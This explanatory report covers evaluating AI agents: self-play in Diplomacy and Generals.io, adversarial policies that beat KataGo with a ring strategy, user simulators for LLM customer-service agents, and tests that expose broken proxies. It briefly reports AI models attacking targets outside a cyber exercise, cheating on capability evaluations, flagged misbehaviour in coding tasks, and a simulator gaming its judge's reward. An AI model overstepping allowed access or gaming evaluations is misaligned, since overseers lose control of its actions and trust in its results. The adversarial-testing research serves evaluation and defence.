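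### Keeping self-play close to human play

One remedy is to start self-play from networks trained on human games. An agent that started this way and kept using the human-based network to propose moves during training scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. But in the 2022 study, agents without further constraint still drifted away from human play as training continued.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the objective in their next agent, Diplodocus. Each player in its training games maximises:

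expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy, and τ is a fixed policy that imitates human games. D is the KL divergence from τ to π, which is large when the player often chooses moves that people rarely make. The weight λ sets how closely the player must follow human habits.

When the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy under this penalty chooses each move with a probability proportional to:

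(human probability of the move) × exp(expected score of the move / λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B has an expected score 0.1 higher. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses B about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B more than 99.9% of the time. The agent can therefore still play unusual moves that are clearly better, but the penalty keeps it from abandoning a human habit for a tiny or imaginary gain. When two conventions work equally well, the agent favours the one people use.

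Diplodocus draws λ at random for each player when it predicts the other players' moves, so its predictions allow for a mixture of strong players and players who follow habit. It then chooses its own move with a low λ. This avoids a weakness of BRBot, an agent that learned a best response to the imitation policy alone and could come to rely on that policy's blunders.

The researchers tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

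| Agent | Games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the λ values used in training. The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games, and its ratings adjust for opponents' strength. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

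DORA scored about average in games with people, roughly as the tests with SearchBot had suggested. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is convincing. But Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players or clearly better than BRBot. The results also depend on anonymity, because people who knew which player was the agent could all attack it. The tournament did not test how the agent would cope with that.

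### Plain self-play at the top of a public ladder

Human data is not always necessary. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid, see only the area near their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for the two-player version with no human games and a reward based only on winning or losing. The agent trained only against its current self, a method that keeps cycling through the same strategies in rock-paper-scissors. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

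The same trained agent then played on the public one-on-one ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won 69.6% of its games against the highest-rated group of human players. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

The deployed network uses a running average of parameters over roughly the last thousand training updates, which may have helped to prevent cycling. Straka and colleagues suggest that this average retains responses to opponents that the current version no longer meets. The convergence proofs do not cover this method because they concern averaging policies rather than parameters, but the averaged network beat the latest one throughout most of training. Self-play was less reliable for an earlier agent in this game. Its developers reported that plain self-play led to an overly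 aggressive, exploitable strategy unless they added rewards for intermediate progress.

These results are strong evidence of how well the agent plays against the people on that ladder. The opponents chose their own strategies, the agent did not change, and one of the best players had 256 games to look for a weakness. However, the evaluation consists of ladder standings, ratings and head-to-head records, which don't measure exploitability. DORA also beat top players, but an exploiter later beat it nine times in ten.

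### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and plays far better than any person in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues froze a 2022 version and trained an adversary against it. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its parameters. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones that searched further ahead.

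The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. After more adversarial training, they found a different weakness, which the unpatched program also had.

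The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The amount KataGo searches is measured in *visits* per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

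The adversary beats KataGo but is not good at Go, and amateurs can beat it. Since KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even at the top level of a real game. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used similar strategies to beat several other leading Go programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years before this, apparently without discovering the weakness.

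#### What the defences achieved

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, which KataGo's developer had already begun in December 2022, a small share of self-play games started from positions that contained such rings. For the second, the researchers alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, in case the network design caused the weakness.

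Each defence faced a newly trained adversary. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' results for the original program and for an early version of the first defence.

| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
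| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rise from 47% to 65% does not mean that the defence got worse, because the adversaries also received different amounts of training. All the adversaries in the table used a variation of the ring strategy. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the defended programs did not generalise from one to the next. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 program and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

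The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Blocking a known attack also took relatively little computing power, as the nine rounds used 18 times as much for attack as for defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, or that training with populations of different agents might find the attacks automatically. Since a different network design did not help, they consider self-play a likely cause of the vulnerability.

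The newest program in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since. Finding out whether the current version is still vulnerable would require training a new adversary against it. An old adversary's failure would not be good evidence that the vulnerability is gone, because every defended version had also learned to beat old adversaries.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost his first game against KataGo but won the next two, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won the second game by protecting this lead, not by a trick. The best player in the world needed a head start to win by conventional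 play, whereas an expert who knew the ring strategy beat an earlier version of KataGo even after giving it a much larger head start.

### When self-play makes an agent worse

An agent can also get worse against weak opponents without the decline showing in its self-play win rate. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Diyansha Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other in a game on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent claims the squares it crosses and can lock a square permanently. The agent with more squares after 250 steps wins.

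After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5% of games against an opponent that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, because the two agents adapted to each other. In another run, where the inputs had inconsistent scales, an agent won 97% to 100% of recent games against its partner but later won only 12.6% against the random opponent.

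Singh describes the result as an equilibrium between two overspecialised policies. It cannot be an equilibrium of the game if only wins and losses count. Neither side has an advantage, so an equilibrium policy would do at least as well as any opponent on average, including a random one. The training reward may explain part of the discrepancy. It also gave points for claiming and locking squares, so one agent's gain was not always the other's loss.

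Replacing the training partner with the random opponent in 20% of games raised the average win rate against that opponent to 77.1% over ten runs (range 55.7% to 93.9%). This is a large improvement for a small change, but the test used the same random opponent that the agents had met in training, so it does not show that they became better against people or against skilled opponents in general. The drop from 73.5% to 21.6% comes from a single run in one small game.

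OpenAI had a similar problem with simulated robots that wrestled and played other physical games. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* explains that the robots learned to counter particular opponents and failed against new ones. The researchers then trained each robot against several others that were learning in parallel, as well as against earlier versions. This variety should prepare an agent for skilled play better than a random opponent would.

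### Choosing opponents for an evaluation

An evaluator should first decide whether the claim is about average opponents or the opponent most able to beat the agent. Showing that an agent beats most players on the ladder requires a different test from showing that nobody can reliably beat it.

#### Testing against average opponents

To support a claim about average opponents, the evaluator should sample the people the agent will meet in deployment and match the playing conditions, including time limits, whether people can practise against the agent, and whether they know which player it is. In a game with more than two players, the other players should be the mix expected in deployment. For Diplomacy, that usually means one agent playing with six people.

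When frequent games with people would be too expensive during training, developers can test the agent against a fixed set of outside opponents, which can reveal a decline that the self-play win rate doesn't show. The set could include a random player, a rule-based program, a model of human play and agents from separate training runs. Developers should keep some of these opponents out of training, so that the agent can't do well against them just because it has practiced against them.

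#### When to train an adversary

A dedicated adversary is worth training if people could gain from defeating the agent, if a single defeat could do serious harm, or if the developer wants to claim that the agent is hard to exploit. This matters more if outsiders can download the agent or play it many times, because they can search for its weaknesses. For a casual game with little at stake, results against ordinary players may be enough.

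The adversary should train against the version of the agent that people will face, using the same amount of search. Testers should also try several training methods and starting points, because both can change the result. One method won 77.0% of games against DORA and another won 90.5%. In KataGo, starting from an early version of the ring adversary led to the unrelated weakness.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares 432 configurations of one kind of attack on six defended agents and finds that the best configurations for one agent often fail against others. Its full evaluation uses 2,328 attackers per agent. These attacks alter what the agent observes rather than play against it, but the KataGo results also suggest that evaluators should train a new adversary after every repair instead of only rerunning the old one.

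If the adversary wins, an expert can study its games and try to copy the strategy by hand to see whether people can exploit the weakness, or only programs that can calculate exact move sequences. If the adversary loses, the evaluator should report how the adversary was trained and how much computing power it used, because the loss shows only that this search found no reliable way to win.

#### Between the average and the worst case

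An evaluator can also report the agent's average result against its hardest opponents, such as the hardest fifth. Suppose an agent wins 90% of games against each of eight opponents, 40% against a ninth and 10% against a tenth. Its overall average is 77%, its average against the hardest fifth is 25%, and its worst result is 10%. A company that runs a game server might care most about the overall average, while one that offers a cash prize for beating the agent should plan for a win rate of 10% or less, since players will copy any strategy that beats it.

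## Using simulated users to train and test language-model agents

A language-model agent for customer service needs practice conversations before it serves real customers. Recruiting people for these is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the customer. This *user simulator* serves the same purpose as a human proxy agent in Overcooked or Hanabi. It usually runs on a model trained to be a helpful assistant, but real customers often behave quite differently.

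### One conversation, three proxies

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, the simulator receives private instructions, such as to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one and pick the most expensive if there are several. The agent sees only the customer's messages, the company's policies and the results of tools that read and change a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and awards 1 or 0.

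Developers who use this set-up may rely on three proxies. The simulator's behaviour stands in for how people would behave. If the simulator also fills in a satisfaction survey, its ratings stand in for people's opinions. The program's score of 1 or 0 stands in for whether the agent served the customer properly. Each proxy can fail separately, so making the simulated customer more realistic would not fix a faulty scoring rule. Even with a perfect rule, developers could not tell from the scores alone that the customer was too easy to serve.

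In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined all three proxies by having 451 people play the customer. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators.

### How closely simulated customers resemble people

Zhou and colleagues summarise the resemblance in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six parts. Four parts compare behaviour. For each habit, such as using polite words, the score is:

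similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (simulator's rate + people's rate)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives about 7 by the same calculation.

The fifth part compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. It groups the tasks by difficulty, finds the difference between the two rates in each group, and subtracts the average difference from 100. The sixth compares survey ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The last column compares separate groups of people with one another, so it shows roughly the highest score to expect from a simulator.

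| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for clarification and expressing doubt | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap, and one of the style measures is how often the customer types a dash. A developer who only wants to know an agent's success rate should therefore look at the difference in success rates separately. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, success rates differed from those with human customers by an average of 8.1 percentage points, no more than they differed between groups of people. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 on the index, well below DeepSeek-V3.1.

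A more capable model is not necessarily a better simulator. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 69.5, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators it did better, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

The transcripts suggest why. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person playing the customer typed a name and postcode, supplied other details only when the agent asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the exact request and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person repeated "wrong reservation", but GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. An agent that meets only customers played by GPT-4o gets little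 practice with missing information or impatience.

Other researchers had built four of the simulators specifically to imitate people, and the agent instead did worse with these than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

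*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap with newer models. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82% to 84% of conversations with customers simulated by three leading models, compared with 63.6% with human customers. However, the human figure is identical to the one for GPT-5.2. If it comes from the earlier study, part of the gap may exist because GPT-5.5 is a better agent than GPT-5.2, not because simulated customers are easier than people.

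Instructing the simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably help. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Over 50 tasks, the share of its messages with polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in estimating the agent's success rate rose from 18 to 29 points.

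### Ratings and rules that disagree with people

After each conversation, people and simulators rated the agent. GPT-5.1's ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. It rated the agent's manner much higher than people did, overrating how human the agent seemed by 1.11 points on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would therefore not correct its ratings.

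The rule-based reward also differed from people's judgments. Participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that it had marked as failures. They rated as failures or only partial successes 33% of those that it had marked as successes. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same for both groups.

This doesn't prove that the program was usually wrong, because a customer cannot see the database and may be delighted with a refund that company policy forbids. But the program can reject a valid solution that its developers did not anticipate, and later audits found mistakes in some τ-bench tasks. The program and the customer measure different things, and a company would normally want an agent that does well on both.

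### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied the online shop with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was always GPT-4o. They first ran all 115 shop tasks with four simulators as the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

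For the human study, the researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each level from zero to five successes, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where simulated runs never succeeded but participants did 30.8% of the time. It overestimated success on tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, where participants succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

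Part of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, in which case it would be grouped with the hardest tasks and appear to have a success rate of zero. Fresh simulated runs of the chosen tasks would show how much of the error remains. The difficulty levels do seem unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks changed level when Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite and repeated the runs.

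The simulator also represented some speakers better than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers allowed for education and experience with AI. But they recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the difference can't be attributed to dialect alone. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

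A simulated test can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with the simulator and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with the simulator but only 24% of those with people. Failures with people usually happened because the customer had misunderstood or left out part of the instructions. A team that saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's use of its tools and might neglect its ability to catch a customer's mistake.

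Both studies found that simulated success rates were too high overall, by up to 14 points in the first and about 5 for Americans in the second. These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different agents, tasks and simulators. More importantly, a small overall error can hide large errors on particular kinds of task. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated and human averages were almost equal, at 50% and 50.6%, because errors on hard and easier tasks cancelled out. A developer therefore cannot correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

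### Training with simulated users

When developers train an agent with a simulated user, the simulator's behavior affects both what the agent learns and how it scores. Few studies have tested whether agents trained this way also work with people.

#### When people are more helpful than the simulator

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a simulated user on several tasks and games, then tested them with people in two guessing games. In one, the agent asks questions to work out what the user is thinking of. The smaller agent scored 0.61 in this game with a simulated user and 0.78 with people, while the larger agent scored 0.56 and 0.78. The test set has 41 puzzles, so these gains are equivalent to solving seven and nine more.

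The simulator usually answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". People treated the game as a joint effort and added hints, for example that an event was in the past but not very long ago. This is the opposite of what happened in τ-bench. However, a player wants the guesser to succeed, while a customer expects the agent to do the work.

Qian and colleagues compared one agent with two kinds of user and found that people made the puzzles easier. The test does not show that training improved the agents' work with people, because it did not also pair people with the untrained agent.

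#### A comparison that people judged

Suh, Raj and colleagues compared user simulators in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Other language models judged each conversation and supplied the reward.

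In a study, 283 participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (± 4.2 points). The training had raised the assistant's reward but made no detectable difference to people. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing model.

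On WildBench, an automated benchmark built from real requests, several assistants trained with role-playing users beat the untrained one in 55% to 61% of cases, and the WildChat version beat it in 68.4%. The benchmark ranked the training methods correctly but indicated larger gains than people reported. The WildChat version's advantage over the simplest role-play version was largest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on the conversation.

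Using a larger simulator produced a better assistant when the simulator was trained on real conversations from WildChat, but not when it was a role-playing model. However, UserLM-8B was also trained on WildChat, and it simulated customers poorly on τ-bench. Simulating open conversation and simulating a customer with a detailed shopping task seem to require different skills.

#### Training with more difficult users

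Two studies from October 2026 train agents with simulated users who are less cooperative or less complete. Both report results for their trained agents only with simulators, not with people.

Phan and colleagues trained a simulator on human conversations, including some in which users had explained why they sent each message. They rewarded it for showing 13 habits of real users, such as gradually changing the requirements or not answering a clarifying question. They then trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. Across eight environments, the first agent scored higher with all nine simulators that neither had trained with, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Written feedback based on the simulated user's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1.

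This is good evidence that the agent did not merely adapt to one simulator. It is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform with people, because the nine simulators may share habits that people lack. A study by Suh and colleagues offers some support for using other simulators as a guide to performance with people. The assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the WildChat simulator, while the one trained with the WildChat simulator also did well with role-playing users. This agrees with the result from human users, but it is only one study of a few small assistants.

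Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, kept the simulator unchanged and hid parts of its replies from the agent. A program randomly replaced sentences in each reply with the word "inaudible", using a set probability for each sentence. The simulated user received no information about which sentences were missing. The table gives success rates for their larger agent on two sets of tasks after standard reinforcement learning.

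| Tasks | Sentences hidden in training | Success with nothing hidden | Success with 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | None | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| Online shop | 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| Bookings | None | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Bookings | 40% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training the agents with incomplete replies brought no clear benefit, even when the test replies left out just as much. The handover robot, however, learned to cope with late partners after training with random delays. The robot could see that its partner had not moved, while the language-model agents often misjudged what information they lacked and said that about half of the details they had already received were missing. Telling an agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often after an incomplete reply, but its success rate barely changed.

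A new training method, in which the agent writes down what it needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap, worked better. The algorithm then compares attempts that reached the same situation to find which next step helped. With 40% of sentences hidden, the larger agent's success in the booking tasks rose to 81.5%. In the shop it reached 42.7%, only a point above the best alternative. A reticent customer may also behave differently from one whose sentences are hidden from the agent, since someone who deliberately holds back a detail knows that the agent doesn't have it.

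#### The simulator's own training reward

Making a simulator more realistic requires a measure of realism, which is another proxy. For *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a user simulator on 21.4 million interactions. It scored 93.2 on the part of the τ-bench index that covers reactions to errors, close to the 93.5 found when groups of people were compared with each other. But when a language model judged the simulator's answers during reinforcement learning, the simulator learned patterns that raised its score without making it more humanlike. The researchers had to build detectors for those patterns to limit the problem.

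### Whether the checks on simulators work

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested measures of simulator quality. They used simulated users to replay real sessions in which people and agents had built things such as websites and games. In some replays they made the simulator worse in one of ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work, pursue a different goal or favour one agent. A good measure should give those replays lower scores.

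Two of the three existing sets of measures detected six of the ten faults, and the third detected five. The behavioural part of the τ-bench similarity index detected none, although it was designed for customer service rather than this kind of work. None of the four detected favouritism, which directly changes the ranking of agents. One set, VISTA, almost always gave higher scores to groups of simulated users who approved broken work than to normal groups.

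The new measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose detected all ten faults. They check whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps to the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. The same team chose both the faults and the measures, so the measures may miss other faults. One of the ten, cutting conversations short, made the simulated users' behaviour as a group look more realistic even on some of the new measures, because the normal simulator talked for longer than people did.

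The team then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions. Each simulator's ranking of nine agents was compared with the real users' ranking. The closest match put about 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, and the simulator with the best overall score got about 10 wrong. MIMESIS had the lowest overall score, even though it had beaten leading models on four other benchmarks. It received less information than some of the other simulators, but the result is a reason to test a simulator on the kind of work it will be used for.

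### Steps for a team that uses simulated users

1. Have people and the simulator attempt the same tasks with the same agent. Compare success separately for easy and hard tasks and for different groups of users, and compare behaviour and ratings separately from success. Use one set of simulated runs to sort tasks by difficulty and another to measure the error.
2. Repeat the test with several simulators, including one that learned from human conversations. If the ranking of agents changes, the choice of simulator is deciding the result. If it stays the same, people may still rank the agents differently.
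3. Withhold information. Let the simulator reveal some details only when the agent asks, and hide parts of some replies. Check whether the agent notices the gap and asks for the right detail, not just how many questions it asks.
4. Spoil the simulator on purpose. Tell it to accept bad work or favour one agent, and confirm that the team's quality checks notice.
5. Keep a human sample for the final judgement, made up of people whose conversations played no part in building or adjusting the simulator. If an agent succeeds about 60% of the time, 165 separate conversations give a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference of 5 points between two agents could easily be chance. The correction method for robot trials, SureSim, can make a small sample go further if simulated and human results agree closely enough.
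6. Repeat the human comparison after training, as with a robot trained in a simulator, and include the untrained agent. If the trained agent's lead over the untrained one is large with the training simulator, smaller with other simulators and absent with people, it has mostly learned to please its simulator.

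## Designing an evaluation that would reveal a broken proxy

Developers usually test a trained policy on held-out data, which are cases from the training environment that weren't used in training. This test catches memorisation, because a mouse that has memorised particular mazes will get lost in new ones. But it can't catch every broken proxy. If the maze generator always puts the cheese in the corner, a mouse that has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese will also score perfectly in the held-out mazes. To expose this proxy, an evaluator has to deliberately change the conditions, starting with those the system will face in deployment.

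### State the claim and what it assumes

Suppose the delivery robot will also collect returned parcels from customers' hands. A testable claim specifies the version of the system, the people and places, the true objective and the required level of performance. "The robot works with people" is too vague. A testable version is that, over its first three months in the city, version 3 of the robot will take at least 90% of returned parcels undamaged at the first attempt and will hurt fewer than one customer in 1,000.

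Agreeing on the wording of the claim may take several meetings, because engineers and managers have to decide what they want. The claim is still too vague if nobody can name a result that would prove it false.

The team then writes down why the proxy should track the objective. The robot's sensor counts a success when the robot has held a parcel alone for half a second. Using that count as evidence assumes that a held parcel is undamaged and that nobody's fingers got caught. Each assumption is an arrow in a causal diagram, and the count is still good evidence in the city only if the mechanisms behind the arrows stay the same there. Any arrow without evidence is a good place to start testing.

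### List what will change

In the city, some customers will stand on steps, some parcels will be wet, and dusk will dim the camera image. People will hesitate or talk on the phone. The robot may also run a compressed version of its network to fit a cheaper chip.

A few days of watching people hand parcels to human couriers will add conditions to this list and show how common each one is. This costs little compared with robot trials. If the finished list contains only conditions the simulator can already vary, the team has probably missed something. Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of robustness studies and found none that tested changes in how the agent observes its surroundings or how the policy runs.

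### Vary each change alone, then in combination

Changing one thing at a time shows which change does the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, using simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Most of the failures therefore depended on ambiguous instructions, though clearer wording did not prevent them all.

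A policy that copes with one change may fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues collected results for two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, on simulated manipulation tasks. PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training, 60% after large colour changes and 16% after large changes in camera position. SGQN succeeded about 89% of the time in training, 32% after the colour changes and 51% after the camera changes. The better choice therefore depends on whether a team expects surfaces to be repainted or cameras to be moved.

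Changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose the robot succeeds in 95% of ordinary collections, 90% with wet parcels and 88% at dusk. If the losses added up, it would succeed in 83% of collections with wet parcels at dusk. If the measured success rate is 60%, combining the two conditions lowers it by another 23 points, which testing them separately could not reveal.

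The number of conditions to test grows quickly as changes are added. With five changes, testing the baseline, each single change and every pair takes 16 conditions, and testing every possible combination takes 32. With ten changes, the figures are 56 and 1,024. A team can test all the pairs in simulation, then test the most damaging ones on the real robot, along with a few others in case different pairs matter there.

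### Reweight by how common each condition is

In the handover study by Khoshnazar and colleagues, one robot succeeded 95% of the time when its usual partner was prompt and 6% of the time when that partner started a second late. If 40% of customers are late, the expected success rate is:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 6% = 59.4%

Each success rate came from 200 trials, so chance variation gives the forecast a standard error of only a point or so. The share of late customers may be much less certain. If the team watched 50 people and 20 were late, that share has a standard error of 6.9 points. Each extra point in the share lowers the forecast success rate by 0.89 points, so this alone gives the forecast a standard error of about 6 points. Watching more customers would therefore improve the forecast far more than running more robot trials.

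The calculation also assumes that customers resemble the tested partners in every other way that matters. The same robot succeeded with only 57.5% of the earliest-starting scripted partners and 27% of the latest-starting ones. Applying the same weights to those figures gives an overall success rate of 45.3%. A forecast for real customers needs success rates from trials with people.

### Measure the true objective on a sample

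Measuring every case directly is often too expensive, but a random sample may be enough. The sample should include cases the proxy counted as successes, since a team that inspects only the failures will miss the broken parcels that passed.

Suppose the sensor counts 900 successes in 1,000 trial collections. The team opens the parcels and questions the customers in 100 of those successes and 50 of the failures, all chosen at random. It finds that 80% of the counted successes were real, and that 10% of the counted failures were fine. The estimated true success rate is:

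0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%

The standard error is about 3.6 points, so the robot is clearly below the claimed 90%, even though the sensor count reached it. At ten minutes each, the 150 inspections take 25 hours. SureSim corrects simulated scores in a similar way.

For language models, direct measurement often means examining how the model reached its answer. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Solving a task in such a test does not by itself show that the model has the skill the task was meant to measure.

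### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a situation makes up a share p of all cases, the chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, that must be no more than 5%, so:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Frequency of the situation | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

By the same formula, if the team sees no failures in 299 trials, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 1,000 collections a day, a 1% rate would still average ten failures a day.

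The robot may not fail the first time it meets a rare situation. If the situation arises in 1% of trials and the robot fails in half of those, the situation causes failures in 0.5% of all trials, and the team needs 598 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these failures.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the team runs ten trials at each of 30 doorways, and 1% of the city's doorways are a problem. The 300 trials have only a 26% chance of including a problem doorway, because repeating a trial at the same doorway doesn't sample a new one. A team that reports "no failures" should therefore state how many separate situations it sampled and what failure rate the result can exclude.

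OpenAI needed a very large sample to compare rare failures. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it had the model write a new final turn for 54,218 coding tasks that staff had given to earlier models, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A random sample of 299 tasks would have had only a 17% chance of including any of Astra's 34.

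### Search for failures on purpose

A tester can stage a rare situation instead of waiting for it to occur. Suppose a child reaches for the parcel in 0.1% of collections. Staging this 100 times with a child-sized dummy might take a day. If the robot pulls the dummy's hand in 30 of those trials, the expected failure rate in the city is 0.1% × 30%, or 3 in every 10,000 collections. The staged trials measure only the 30%, so the team still has to observe customers to estimate the 0.1%.

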